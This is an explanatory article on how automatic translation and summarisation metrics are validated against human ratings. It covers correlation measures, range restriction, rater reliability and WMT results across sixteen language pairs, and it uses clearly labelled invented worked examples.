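# How far automatic text-generation metrics agree with human judgment across languages and quality levels

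## How generated text is scored and how the scores are checked against people

An automatic evaluation metric scores the quality of a machine-written text without anyone reading it. Researchers use such metrics mostly in machine translation and summarisation, where one experiment can produce thousands of outputs and human raters are slow and expensive. The scores are useful only to the extent that they agree with the judgment of competent readers, so researchers check them against human ratings of the same texts. Much of this checking happens at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers have compared metrics with human ratings since 2007.

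Anyone who wants to use a metric in place of human raters needs to know whether its agreement with them changes with the language or with the quality of the systems being compared. For example, a metric that separates bad translations from good ones may fail to separate good from slightly better. Neither question has a direct answer, because measured agreement depends on the human ratings and the choice of texts as well as on the metric. When agreement drops for a language such as Bhojpuri, or among the strongest systems, the metric may be performing worse, but it is also possible that the raters were less consistent or that the systems were too close in quality for any method to rank them reliably.

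### Counting shared words and characters

The oldest metrics in common use compare the output with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues published in 2002, counts n-grams, that is, runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four it computes a precision pₙ: the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP, because a very short output could otherwise reach perfect precision by leaving out everything difficult:

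BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. For a shorter output, it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length.

For example, a reference might be the eight-word sentence "The committee approved the new budget on Tuesday". One system produces "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday", which omits a detail. Another produces "The committee rejected the new budget on Tuesday", which reverses the meaning.

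| | "new" left out | "rejected" for "approved" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 7 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| Two-word runs | 5 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Three-word runs | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Four-word runs | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.867 | 1 |
| BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 51.5 | 59.5 |

The wrong translation scores eight points higher than the other. A correct paraphrase, "On Tuesday the committee passed the new budget", scores lower than both. It shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so p₄ is zero, and so is the whole score unless the software adds a smoothing term. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where the counts are pooled over hundreds of sentences and these sentence-level errors partly cancel out.

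ROUGE, the standard metric family in summarisation since Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in 2004, instead measures how much of the reference the output covers. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 compute this recall for single words and two-word runs. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Both translations of the committee sentence score 7/8 on ROUGE-1, 5/7 on ROUGE-2 and 7/8 on ROUGE-L.

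Word matching also treats languages unequally. Finnish *talossa* means "in the house" and *talosta* means "out of the house", but BLEU counts them as two different words. chrF, which Maja Popović proposed in 2015, compares runs of up to six characters, so *talossa* matches *talosta* on three of its five three-character runs. It combines precision P and recall R as 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight. Chinese and Japanese pose a more basic problem because neither puts spaces between words. For *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) had to use a separate word-splitting program for each language to compute BLEU for translations into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They also ran spBLEU, which splits text in every language into subword pieces with one common tool.

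### Comparing meaning with neural networks

BERTScore replaces the exact match with a graded one. A pre-trained language model turns each word of the output and the reference into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. For each output word, the metric finds the reference word with the most similar embedding, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two, and averages these similarities into a precision. Matching each reference word to the output in the same way gives a recall, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. YiSi-1 works similarly but gives more weight to rare words, which tend to carry more of the content. Neither metric learns from human ratings, but both depend on the underlying model. For most languages at WMT25 this was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that probably produces poorer embeddings for languages in which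 it was trained on little text.

Learned metrics are trained to predict human scores. COMET-22, which WMT still uses as a baseline, passes the source text, the translation and the reference through XLM-RoBERTa to obtain one embedding for each. A small network combines the three embeddings into a single number, and training adjusts the weights to bring that number close to the score human raters gave. Lavie and colleagues list its training data as WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 plus one further corpus. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Google metric built from the open-weights language model Gemma 3. It uses the model as an encoder and adds a regression head, a layer that outputs one number. The metric was trained first on older 0–100 ratings and then on a mixture of those ratings and expert error counts, with a label in the input to mark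 which kind of score to predict.

A learned metric can penalise "rejected" because people penalised similar errors in its training data. Relying on those ratings is also a weakness, because the metric reflects the languages, text types and rater habits in the data, and languages without ratings contribute nothing to the fit.

Some metrics don't need a reference translation. COMETKiwi has the same general design as COMET but takes only the source and the translation as input. Reference-free scoring, which translation researchers call quality estimation, is the only automatic option when no reference exists. A translation system can also use it to pick the highest-scoring of many candidates, but this makes similar metrics less reliable for judging that system later. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its ranking, which is based on automatic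 metrics alone, may favour systems that re-rank candidates in this way and that the human ranking would supersede it.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate a translation. Lavie and colleagues tested twelve of them, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Qwen 3, with one fixed prompt and no examples or additional training. Participants in the same task used more elaborate set-ups. One team prompted a Gemma model for seven scores on aspects such as accuracy and fluency before asking for an overall score, and another used OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The distinction between LLM judges and learned metrics has become less clear, since the learned metric MetricX-25 is itself a language model with a different output layer.

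The WMT25 organisers also checked their own test by running two "sentinel" metrics that deliberately lack information needed to judge a translation. One scores a translation from the source text alone, and the other from the translation alone. If either agreed closely with the human ratings, those ratings would be predictable from something other than translation quality, such as how hard the source sentence is.

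### From sliders to marked errors

Human evaluation has changed as much as the metrics have. WMT began in 2006 with five-point scales for adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether the language is good). For several years it then asked raters to rank competing outputs, and from 2017 it used direct assessment (DA), in which a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so the organisers usually standardise each person's scores before averaging them. DA is quick and needs no special training. For translations into English, WMT used crowd workers, who compared the output with a reference translation and so did not need to know the source language.

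Doubts about this arrangement grew as the systems improved. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) pointed out that the studies favouring crowd workers had used older, weaker translation systems, and that their findings might not hold for neural ones. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) took ten sets of translations from WMT 2020, including human translations, for each of English–German and Chinese–English, and had professional translators mark every error with the whole document in view. The professionals ranked all the human translations first in both language pairs by a wide margin. In Chinese–English, the two human versions averaged 3.43 and 3.62 penalty points per segment, against 5.03 for the best machine. WMT's original raters had scored only one of those two human versions, and they ranked it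 last of nine. The original raters' system ranking correlated weakly with the professionals' ranking for English–German and negatively for Chinese–English.

The original ratings may have failed because of the crowd raters or because of the slider they used. "Crowd ratings" is a loose label, since the original English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators. To compare raters on a different scale, Freitag and colleagues also collected 0–6 ratings from both professionals and crowd workers. The professionals again ranked the human translations highest and mostly agreed with the error-based ranking. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation system first and one of the human translations seventh. This suggests that the raters were more to blame than the scale, but the professionals rated each segment three times and the crowd only once, so some of the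 gap may be noise.

The most awkward result for the study of metrics was that almost every automatic metric agreed with the experts better than WMT's own human ratings did. The average system-level correlation of the English–German metrics was 0.54 against the old ratings and 0.88 against the expert ones. For Chinese–English it rose from 0.32 to 0.55, which could still be chance with so few systems. The metrics and translations were the same in both comparisons, so a low correlation can be due to the raters. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, therefore stopped using DA as the standard and paid for expert annotation of three language pairs. They found the same pattern on new data. For two of the three pairs, DA ranked human translations below those of many machines, and most metrics correlated better with the experts than DA did.

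The expert method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators highlight each error, assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grade it as minor or major. The usual scheme deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In the committee sentence, an annotator would probably deduct 1 point for the missing "new" and 5 for "rejected", while BLEU ranks the two errors in the opposite order. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They also deducted 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse, and capped the number of errors at five per segment. The company Unbabel, which annotated English–Russian for WMT21, uses a version that adds a "critical" grade at 10 points and divides by the length of the text.

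Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that rating a segment with MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as rating it with a slider. Low-resource languages may also have no trained annotators. In the WMT 2020 data, a stable ranking took about 950 ratings per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English.

Kocmi and colleagues proposed error span annotation (ESA) as a compromise. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, without categories, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still in view. In one example, a sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard, the German output translated chard as *Schmalz* (lard) and received 17. Another sentence, with a poor choice of verb for "entered", received 70. To test the protocol, they re-rated thirteen English–German translations from WMT23, which form 78 pairs.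 ESA ordered 94.9% of the pairs the same way as the original expert MQM annotation, and so did a new round of MQM. Two rounds of MQM, the best human method, therefore disagreed on about four of the 78 pairs, and no metric should do better than that except by luck. Although the test covered only one well-resourced language pair, WMT has adopted ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports that professional annotators used it for all but two of the evaluated language pairs, which kept MQM.

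### Agreement on systems and agreement on sentences

Suppose N systems each translate the same M segments, where a segment is a sentence or a paragraph, and people and a metric both score all N × M translations. To measure system-level agreement, researchers average each system's scores over the segments and check whether the metric's N averages agree with the human averages. This agreement matters when choosing the better system. Segment-level agreement concerns individual translations, such as which of two translations of a sentence is better. WMT now compares only translations of the same segment with one another, because otherwise a metric could score well just by reflecting that some source sentences are harder than others.

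Averaging segment scores for each system removes much of the noise, so agreement can be very different at the segment and system levels. At WMT21, Google's and Unbabel's annotators both marked 5,056 English–German segments from TED talks. Their segment scores correlated at only 0.21, but their rankings of the systems were fairly consistent.

The oldest measures of agreement are correlation coefficients. Pearson's r is the covariance of human and metric scores divided by the product of their standard deviations; it is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores. It equals (C – D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of items that human and metric scores order the same way (concordant) and D is the number they order differently (discordant). Pairwise accuracy is C / (C + D), the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do.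 Without ties, τ equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the two carry the same information.

In an invented example, human raters give systems A, B, C and D average scores of 82, 80, 74 and 60, and a metric gives them 84, 86, 80 and 62. The p-values in the table, also invented, indicate how strong the evidence is from the human ratings and from the metric.

| Pair | Human lead | Metric lead | Same order? | Human p | Metric p | 1 – difference in p |
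|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A by 2 | B by 2 | no | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A, C | A by 8 | A by 4 | yes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| A, D | A by 22 | A by 22 | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B, C | B by 6 | B by 6 | yes | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| B, D | B by 20 | B by 24 | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C, D | C by 14 | C by 18 | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The metric and the human raters order five of the six pairs the same way, so pairwise accuracy is 0.83 and τ is 0.67. Pearson's r is 0.98, mostly because both score D far below the rest. Without D, r falls to 0.84 and pairwise accuracy to 0.67, even though the other scores are unchanged. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

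Pairwise accuracy can reveal faults in the reference translations, as it did at WMT21. The only reference for the Chinese–English TED talks contained more than one major error per segment on average. Using that reference, the reference-based metrics ordered 42% of system pairs correctly, less than the 50% expected by chance. With a new and better reference, they ordered 64% correctly.

Pairwise accuracy treats the narrow miss between A and B like any other mistake. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, therefore proposed soft pairwise accuracy, SPA, which compares how confident the two sides are. For each pair of systems a program shuffles the two systems' scores at random within each segment, about a thousand times, and records how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. That share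 is the p-value. Near 0 it means confidence that the first system is better, near 1 that it is worse, and 0.5 that the two are indistinguishable. SPA is the average over all pairs of

1 – |p(human) – p(metric)|

These terms are in the last column of the table, and their mean is 0.92. The metric loses 0.4 for its doubtful mistake on A and B, whereas pairwise accuracy deducted a full point. The rule also lowers a metric's score when it assigns high confidence to a difference between two systems that people cannot tell apart, even if it ranks the better system first.

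Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) mainly helps in telling metrics apart. With 14 systems there are only 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy has few usable values. On the English–German data of WMT 2022, Thompson and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy gave only 11 different values for 21 metrics, while SPA gave each metric a different value. Across six data sets, SPA also produced 31% more statistically significant comparisons between metrics. It has a technical flaw because its shuffling works on averages of segment scores, and BLEU and chrF do not calculate system scores that way. WMT used Spearman's rank correlation up to 2013, Pearson's r from 2014 to 2020 and pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023, and it has used SPA since 2024. Figures from these different periods are therefore not directly comparable.

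### Ties at the segment level

Exact ties are common among single translations, though rare among system averages. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that 53% of English–German pairs in the WMT 2022 expert ratings had equal scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. The versions of Kendall's τ then in use gave no credit for recognising such a tie. In their example, human raters give six translations penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because it scores the four perfect translations differently. Three of the formulas WMT had used give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78.

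Deutsch and colleagues replace τ with an accuracy that counts a pair as correct if the metric orders it correctly or correctly scores it as a tie. Under this measure, the first metric scores 0.93 and the second 0.60. This puts learned metrics at a disadvantage because they output long decimals and almost never produce exact ties, while LLM judges tend to reuse a few round numbers. On the English–German pairs, the learned metric MetricX produced ties 0.7% of the time and a GPT-4 judge 69.6%. Tie calibration corrects for this by counting any two scores closer than a threshold ε as tied. With ε at 0.05, for example, scores of 0.91 and 0.93 are a tie. A program searches for the ε that gives the metric its highest accuracy. The best threshold for one data set may not suit another. For Chinese–English, the best value on the 2021 ratings did not transfer to the 2022 ratings, which had far more ties.

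A metric that calls every pair a tie scored a calibrated accuracy of 0.534 on the English–German data, and the best real metric scored 0.605. Calibration can always set ε high enough to tie every pair, so the minimum score is the share of pairs that the human raters tied. For Chinese–English that share was 42%. It should rise as systems improve and more translations are free of errors, and it probably falls where raters use ESA's 100-point scale instead of counting errors. A segment-level accuracy of 0.55 may therefore be a respectable result in one language pair and barely above the minimum in another.

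## Why measured agreement depends on the spread of quality and the number of systems

System-level agreement also depends on which systems are compared. A metric whose errors are the same size in two comparisons can correlate with human ratings at 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other, because the systems in the second are closer in quality. Psychologists worked out most of the relevant statistics for entrance exams and hiring tests, where they want to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants but only see how those admitted or hired perform.

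### A narrower range of quality

Let r be the correlation between metric and human scores across a full set of systems. Let u be the standard deviation of the human scores in a narrower group, such as the strongest systems, divided by their standard deviation in the full set. The correlation in the narrower group is then

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² – 1))

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, point out that the loss depends on r as well as on u. If r is 0.9, for example, differences in quality account for 0.81 of the variance in the metric's scores, and the metric's own errors account for the remaining 0.19. In a group with u = 0.3, quality contributes only 0.81 × 0.3² = 0.073, but the errors still contribute 0.19. Quality now accounts for 28% of the variance, so the correlation falls from 0.9 to √0.28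 = 0.53, even though the metric has not changed.

| Correlation in the full set | u = 0.5 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Weaker metrics lose proportionally more. Halving the spread costs the 0.9 metric a fifth of its correlation and the 0.5 metric almost half.

The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* compares scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The scores correlate at 0.66 in the full sample but at 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, whose SAT scores have 0.51 times the standard deviation of the full sample. The range restriction formula predicts 0.41. It assumes that the two scores are linearly related and that the errors are equally large at every level. If a metric's errors grow among the best systems, its correlation with human judgment in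 that group would be lower than the formula predicts.

Choosing cases from the extremes raises measured agreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on 300 responses sampled from low, middle and high judge scores. The paper warns that this sampling raises the measured agreement by widening the range of scores.

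Languages can differ in the same way. Suppose a metric makes equally large errors in German and Hausa, but the human scores of the Hausa systems have a standard deviation of 10 points and those of the German systems only 3, because every German system is good. A correlation of 0.9 in Hausa would then correspond to 0.53 in German, and a reader might conclude that the metric handles Hausa better.

The formula applies to Pearson's r, but rank correlations also fall when the spread of quality narrows. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) tested this in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, using SummEval, a collection of news summaries from 16 systems with human ratings. Across all 120 pairs of systems, BERTScore reached a Kendall's τ of 0.77, meaning it ordered about 89% of pairs correctly. For the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScores, τ was 0.42,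 or about 71% correct. For pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, ROUGE-1's τ was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on a second collection. The average improvement in the summarisation papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed was 0.5 points. Maxime Peyrard had argued in 2019 that metrics work less well for high-scoring summaries.

### Noise in the human ratings

Human scores are only an estimate of quality. Their reliability is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the texts, and researchers estimate it by having several people rate the same texts. Random rating errors lower the correlation by a simple rule:

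observed r = true r × √reliability

When human scores have a reliability of 0.6, a metric that correlates at 0.9 with true quality correlates at 0.70 with those scores. A perfect metric would reach 0.77.

Single ratings are often less reliable than that. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses scores that 80 trained raters gave the same 140 samples of second-language speech. A single rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371, so even a perfect scoring program could reach a correlation of only 0.61 with them. The mean of all 80 raters had a reliability of about 0.98, which raises the limit to 0.99. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings of texts written by language models had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55. By the standard formula for averaged ratings,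 the mean of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.75.

Reliability also depends on the range of quality. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses a correction formula that can be rearranged to give the reliability in a narrower group as 1 − (1 − R)/u², where R is the reliability in the full set and u is the standard deviation of ratings in the narrower group divided by that in the full set. If raters have a reliability of 0.95 across all systems, their reliability falls to 0.44 in a group with u = 0.3, even if they work just as carefully. This loss of reliability adds to the direct effect of the narrower range on the correlation. If the metric correlates at 0.9 with true quality across all systems, its observed correlation with the ratings falls from 0.88 to 0.26 in the narrower group.

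Across a wide range of systems, rater noise seems to matter much less. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, analysed 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019. They resampled the ratings and test sentences thousands of times to separate disagreement caused by noise in the human ratings, variance from the choice of test sentences, and bias. A metric is biased in this sense if it would prefer the worse system even with unlimited test data and perfect ratings.

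A flawless metric would still disagree with the ratings on an estimated 5% of pairs. BERTScore disagreed on 10.2%, of which 8.6 percentage points were bias, and BLEU on 14.1%, of which 12.7 points were bias. Rater noise added at most one point to any metric's error, because the metrics' verdicts were usually uncertain on the same pairs as the raters' verdicts. When a metric's verdict is uncertain, a wrong human verdict lowers its measured error about as often as it raises it. These figures are averages over many easy pairs, and the analysis assumes that the crowd raters had no systematic preferences. If they did, as the expert ratings for WMT 2020 suggest, some of the apparent metric bias is actually rater bias.

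### Outliers and small numbers of systems

In the earlier four-system example, the weakest system raised a Pearson correlation that was already high. One very bad system can also produce a high correlation by itself. In this second invented example, the metric is useless for ranking systems A to E.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 41 |
| B | 81 | 45 |
| C | 82 | 44 |
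| D | 83 | 43 |
| E | 84 | 42 |
| F | 50 | 20 |

Without F, Pearson's r is exactly 0, and the metric orders four of the ten pairs correctly. With F, r is 0.98. This mostly reflects the metric's ability to tell F from the other systems, which any reader could do after a few sentences. Pairwise accuracy also rises, from 40% to 60%, because the five new pairs all include F and are easy to order. Nitika Mathur and colleagues showed in 2020 that outliers had inflated correlations in real WMT data.

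A correlation calculated from only a few systems is an imprecise estimate. The usual way to find its confidence interval is to apply Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 – r)), which has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n – 3), where n is the number of systems. For r = 0.7, z is 0.867. With ten systems, the standard error is 0.378. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to correlations gives a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.92. The interval runs from –0.80 to 0.99 with four systems, and from 0.37 to 0.87 with twenty. This calculation assumes that the systems are independent draws from a larger population, which is doubtful when many of them share training data or a base model.

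The formula divides by zero when there are only three systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares metrics with human judgments on three systems and notes that Spearman's rank correlation can then take only a few values. Without ties, these are –1, –0.5, 0.5 and 1. A metric that ranked the systems at random would have a one-in-six chance of a perfect correlation.

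Small changes also look large when there are few systems. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which covers nine systems, the τ of chrF and a document-level version of BLEU rises from 0.67 in one test condition to 0.89 in another. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so this rise means that the metrics ordered 34 pairs as people did instead of 30. The researchers warn that such figures are sensitive to noise. They also suggest that reference-free metrics correlate less well with human judgments partly because their scores cover only 3–6% of the scale. A narrow range matters only if it is small compared with the metric's random fluctuations, because multiplying every score by ten would widen the range and leave the correlation the same.

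Rating more sentences makes each system's average more precise but does not increase n. Deutsch and colleagues resampled the 100 rated documents in SummEval and found a 95% interval from –0.09 to 0.84 for the τ of ROUGE-2. That interval reflects only variation in which documents people rated, because the 16 systems were held fixed. When they computed the metrics on all 11,490 test documents instead of the 100, the intervals shrank by half on average for SummEval but by only 16% for the second collection. The human rankings remained unstable because people had still rated only 100 documents per system.

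Segment-level correlations use far more data points than system-level ones, so they reach statistical significance much more easily. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), every sentence-level correlation between a metric and human ratings was significant, but only one system-level correlation was. This does not mean that the metrics agreed with human ratings better for sentences than for systems.

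### Pooling languages

Studies of several languages sometimes calculate one correlation from all the scores, which can be badly misleading. Suppose four German systems have human scores of 80, 82, 84 and 86 and metric scores of 72, 74, 71 and 73. The correlation is 0. If four Hausa systems score exactly 30 points lower on both measures, their correlation is also 0. But the pooled correlation of the eight systems is 0.99, because both the metric and the raters give the Hausa systems lower scores than the German ones.

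Pooling languages can also lower the correlation. Suppose the systems in German and Hausa have the same human scores of 80, 82, 84 and 86. If a metric ranks them perfectly within each language but scores Hausa 20 points lower than German at the same human quality, the correlation is 1 in each language and 0.22 when the two are pooled. A learned metric could behave like this if its scale shifts in languages that were rare in its training data. Its rankings within each language would be fine, but its scores would not reliably show whether the Hausa translations are worse than the German ones.

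Research on African languages shows both kinds of error, though in correlations between quantities other than metric scores and human ratings. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tests whether statistics of a model's internal representations predict which inputs are hard for it. After the researchers controlled for language, the correlation for one statistic fell from 0.296 to 0.061, and the correlation for another went from –0.009 to –0.127. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), the correlation was –0.18 when results from three language models were pooled, but between 0.37 and 0.60 within each model.

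Pooling over source sentences causes the same problem at the segment level. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a sentinel metric that reads only the source text scores 0.000 under one measure of agreement and 0.262 under another, which puts it thirteenth among the metrics compared. All of the 0.262 must come from differences between source sentences.

### Three explanations for a fall in agreement

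A lower correlation in one subgroup could come from a harder comparison, a less accurate metric or noisier human ratings, and the correlation alone does not show which.

Suppose a metric correlates at 0.9 with human ratings across all systems, but at only 0.35 among the nine strongest, whose true quality varies 0.3 times as much. The narrower range alone would lower the correlation to 0.53. It would fall further to 0.35 if the metric's errors were 1.7 times as large among strong systems, perhaps because it penalises good paraphrases. It would also fall to 0.35 if the metric's errors were unchanged but the human ratings had a reliability of 0.44. But with nine systems, the 95% interval around 0.35 runs from –0.41 to 0.82, so the difference between 0.53 and 0.35 may be due to chance.

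To check for noisier ratings, researchers need several independent ratings of the same outputs in both groups. They can then estimate the reliability of each group's ratings and divide the observed correlation by the square root of that reliability. If rater noise caused the fall, agreement should also rise as they add ratings. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses a related measure from exam scoring, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the automatic score and the error-free human score to the variance of the error-free score. This measure removes rater noise but still depends on the spread of true scores. With an average squared error of 4, it is 0.84 if the true variance is 25 and 0.20 if the true variance is 5.

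*Beyond correlation* (2024) explores another approach, grouping items by how much the human raters disagree and analysing each group separately. However, the items on which everyone agrees may be mostly very good or very bad, and this wider range of quality would also raise the correlation. Reliability is also limited because it measures only consistency, so raters who share a mistaken preference look highly reliable.

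Researchers can test whether a metric is worse at ranking strong systems, or whether those systems are just closer in quality, by comparing pairs with similar gaps in human ratings. They might take all pairs in which one system leads by two to three points, both among strong systems and among weak ones, and compare how often the metric scores the leader higher. If the rates are similar and the ratings are equally reliable, the lower correlation among strong systems comes from their narrower range of quality. If the rate is lower among strong systems, the metric is worse at ranking them. Matching is harder across languages because the raters are different people, and a three-point gap in Hausa may not mean the same as one in German.

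Many studies are too small to measure agreement reliably. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compares GPT-4o as a judge with human graders on questions from a Japanese school assessment. In the Japanese part, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human graders' scores was about 0 across the tested models. That part had only four open-ended questions, and human graders marked only about 25% of answers correct, so the researchers suspect that the small sample and narrow range of scores explain the low correlation. Their advice to use the judge cautiously is reasonable, but the result is not evidence that GPT-4o handles Japanese poorly.

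### Choosing between two close systems

Even if range restriction completely explains a low correlation, it is still the relevant figure for choosing between two close systems. Psychologists usually correct such correlations upward because they use their tests on all applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Cyril Burt's complaint about the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance exam by how well it ranks the students it admitted. But a developer who compares a new translation system with last month's version is choosing within the narrow group, so correcting 0.53 back up to 0.9 would describe agreement on a different set of systems.

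The wider set of systems is also arbitrary. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* criticises range corrections in hiring research because it is hard to say which population they should be based on. In translation, the "full range" depends on which systems took part, and adding a few very poor ones would widen it.

The chance of a correct choice is easier to interpret. Suppose the metric's error for each system has a standard deviation of 2 points on the human scale and the errors are independent. If one system is truly 10 points better, the metric scores it higher almost every time. For a 3-point difference, it does so about 86% of the time, and for a 1-point difference, about 64%. The metric's typical error is the same in all three cases, but a developer who relies on it for 1-point improvements will choose the worse system about one time in three. Each mistake loses only 1 point of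 quality, so a long series of choices should still lead to better systems.

Human raters also have trouble ranking systems of similar quality. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a 1-point difference on WMT's 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from annotators who make no random errors. The five best Chinese–English systems in 2019 were less than 3 points apart. Across their data, BERTScore identified the better system about as often as a human evaluation with 600 judgments per system would have. It can therefore be more accurate than a small human evaluation, but running it on more sentences would not improve it much, because most of its error was bias.

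## Translation shared tasks: agreement by language pair

WMT tests metrics on the output of its yearly translation competition. The organisers release source texts, research groups submit translations, and the organisers add output from commercial services and general-purpose language models. Teams in the metrics task receive these translations, with references where they exist but without human ratings, and return a score for every segment. Meanwhile, people rate the same translations. For each language pair, the organisers compare the metric scores with the human ratings, using soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments.

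Many metrics get similar results, so the organisers test each pair of metrics for a significant difference, using 1,000 random resamplings. Metrics that do not differ significantly usually share a rank. The main result is an average that weights every language pair equally, so a metric can have a good average even if it fails completely in one language.

Early editions covered many languages but relied on human ratings that later proved doubtful. In 2019, Qingsong Ma and colleagues reported results for eighteen language pairs, using direct assessment. For translations from English, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the human ratings ranged from about 0.74 for Gujarati to 0.99 for Lithuanian, with German at 0.92. The amount of available text does not explain this order, because far less exists in Lithuanian than in German. Later editions used expert annotation, which limited the main test to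 a few pairs. These were English–German, Chinese–English and Hebrew–English in 2023, and English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese in 2024. Learned metrics outperformed BLEU and chrF in both years. Hebrew was the only less-resourced language, so these two editions offer little evidence on how agreement depends on the language.

### Sixteen language pairs in 2025

For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues tested 48 metrics on sixteen language pairs. Thirteen were from English into Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Russian, Serbian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Chinese, Italian and Korean. The other three were Czech–German, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese. Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, have very little text for training a model. Each language pair had about 20 translation systems, which gives roughly 190 pairs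 of systems for a metric to rank.

The organisers used a program that predicts difficulty from the source text alone to pick hard paragraphs from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts. For the human evaluation, they kept only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. This saves effort, because raters learn little from twenty near-identical translations, but the results may not carry over to ordinary text, where systems differ less.

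Raters scored fourteen of the pairs with ESA and the other two, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, with MQM. Each translation scored with ESA received two independent ratings, but the second set arrived too late for most of the analysis, so the main results use the first. Professional translators wrote references for fourteen pairs. English–Italian had none by design, and the Maasai references were not ready in time.

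The averages over the fourteen pairs with references reversed the order of recent years:

| Metric | What it uses | Systems (SPA) | Segments (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | word embeddings and a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| spBLEU | shared subword pieces | 0.784 | 0.551 |
| BLEU | shared words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | word embeddings and a reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
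| MetricX-25 | training on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | training on human ratings and a reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel | the translation alone | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | training on human ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
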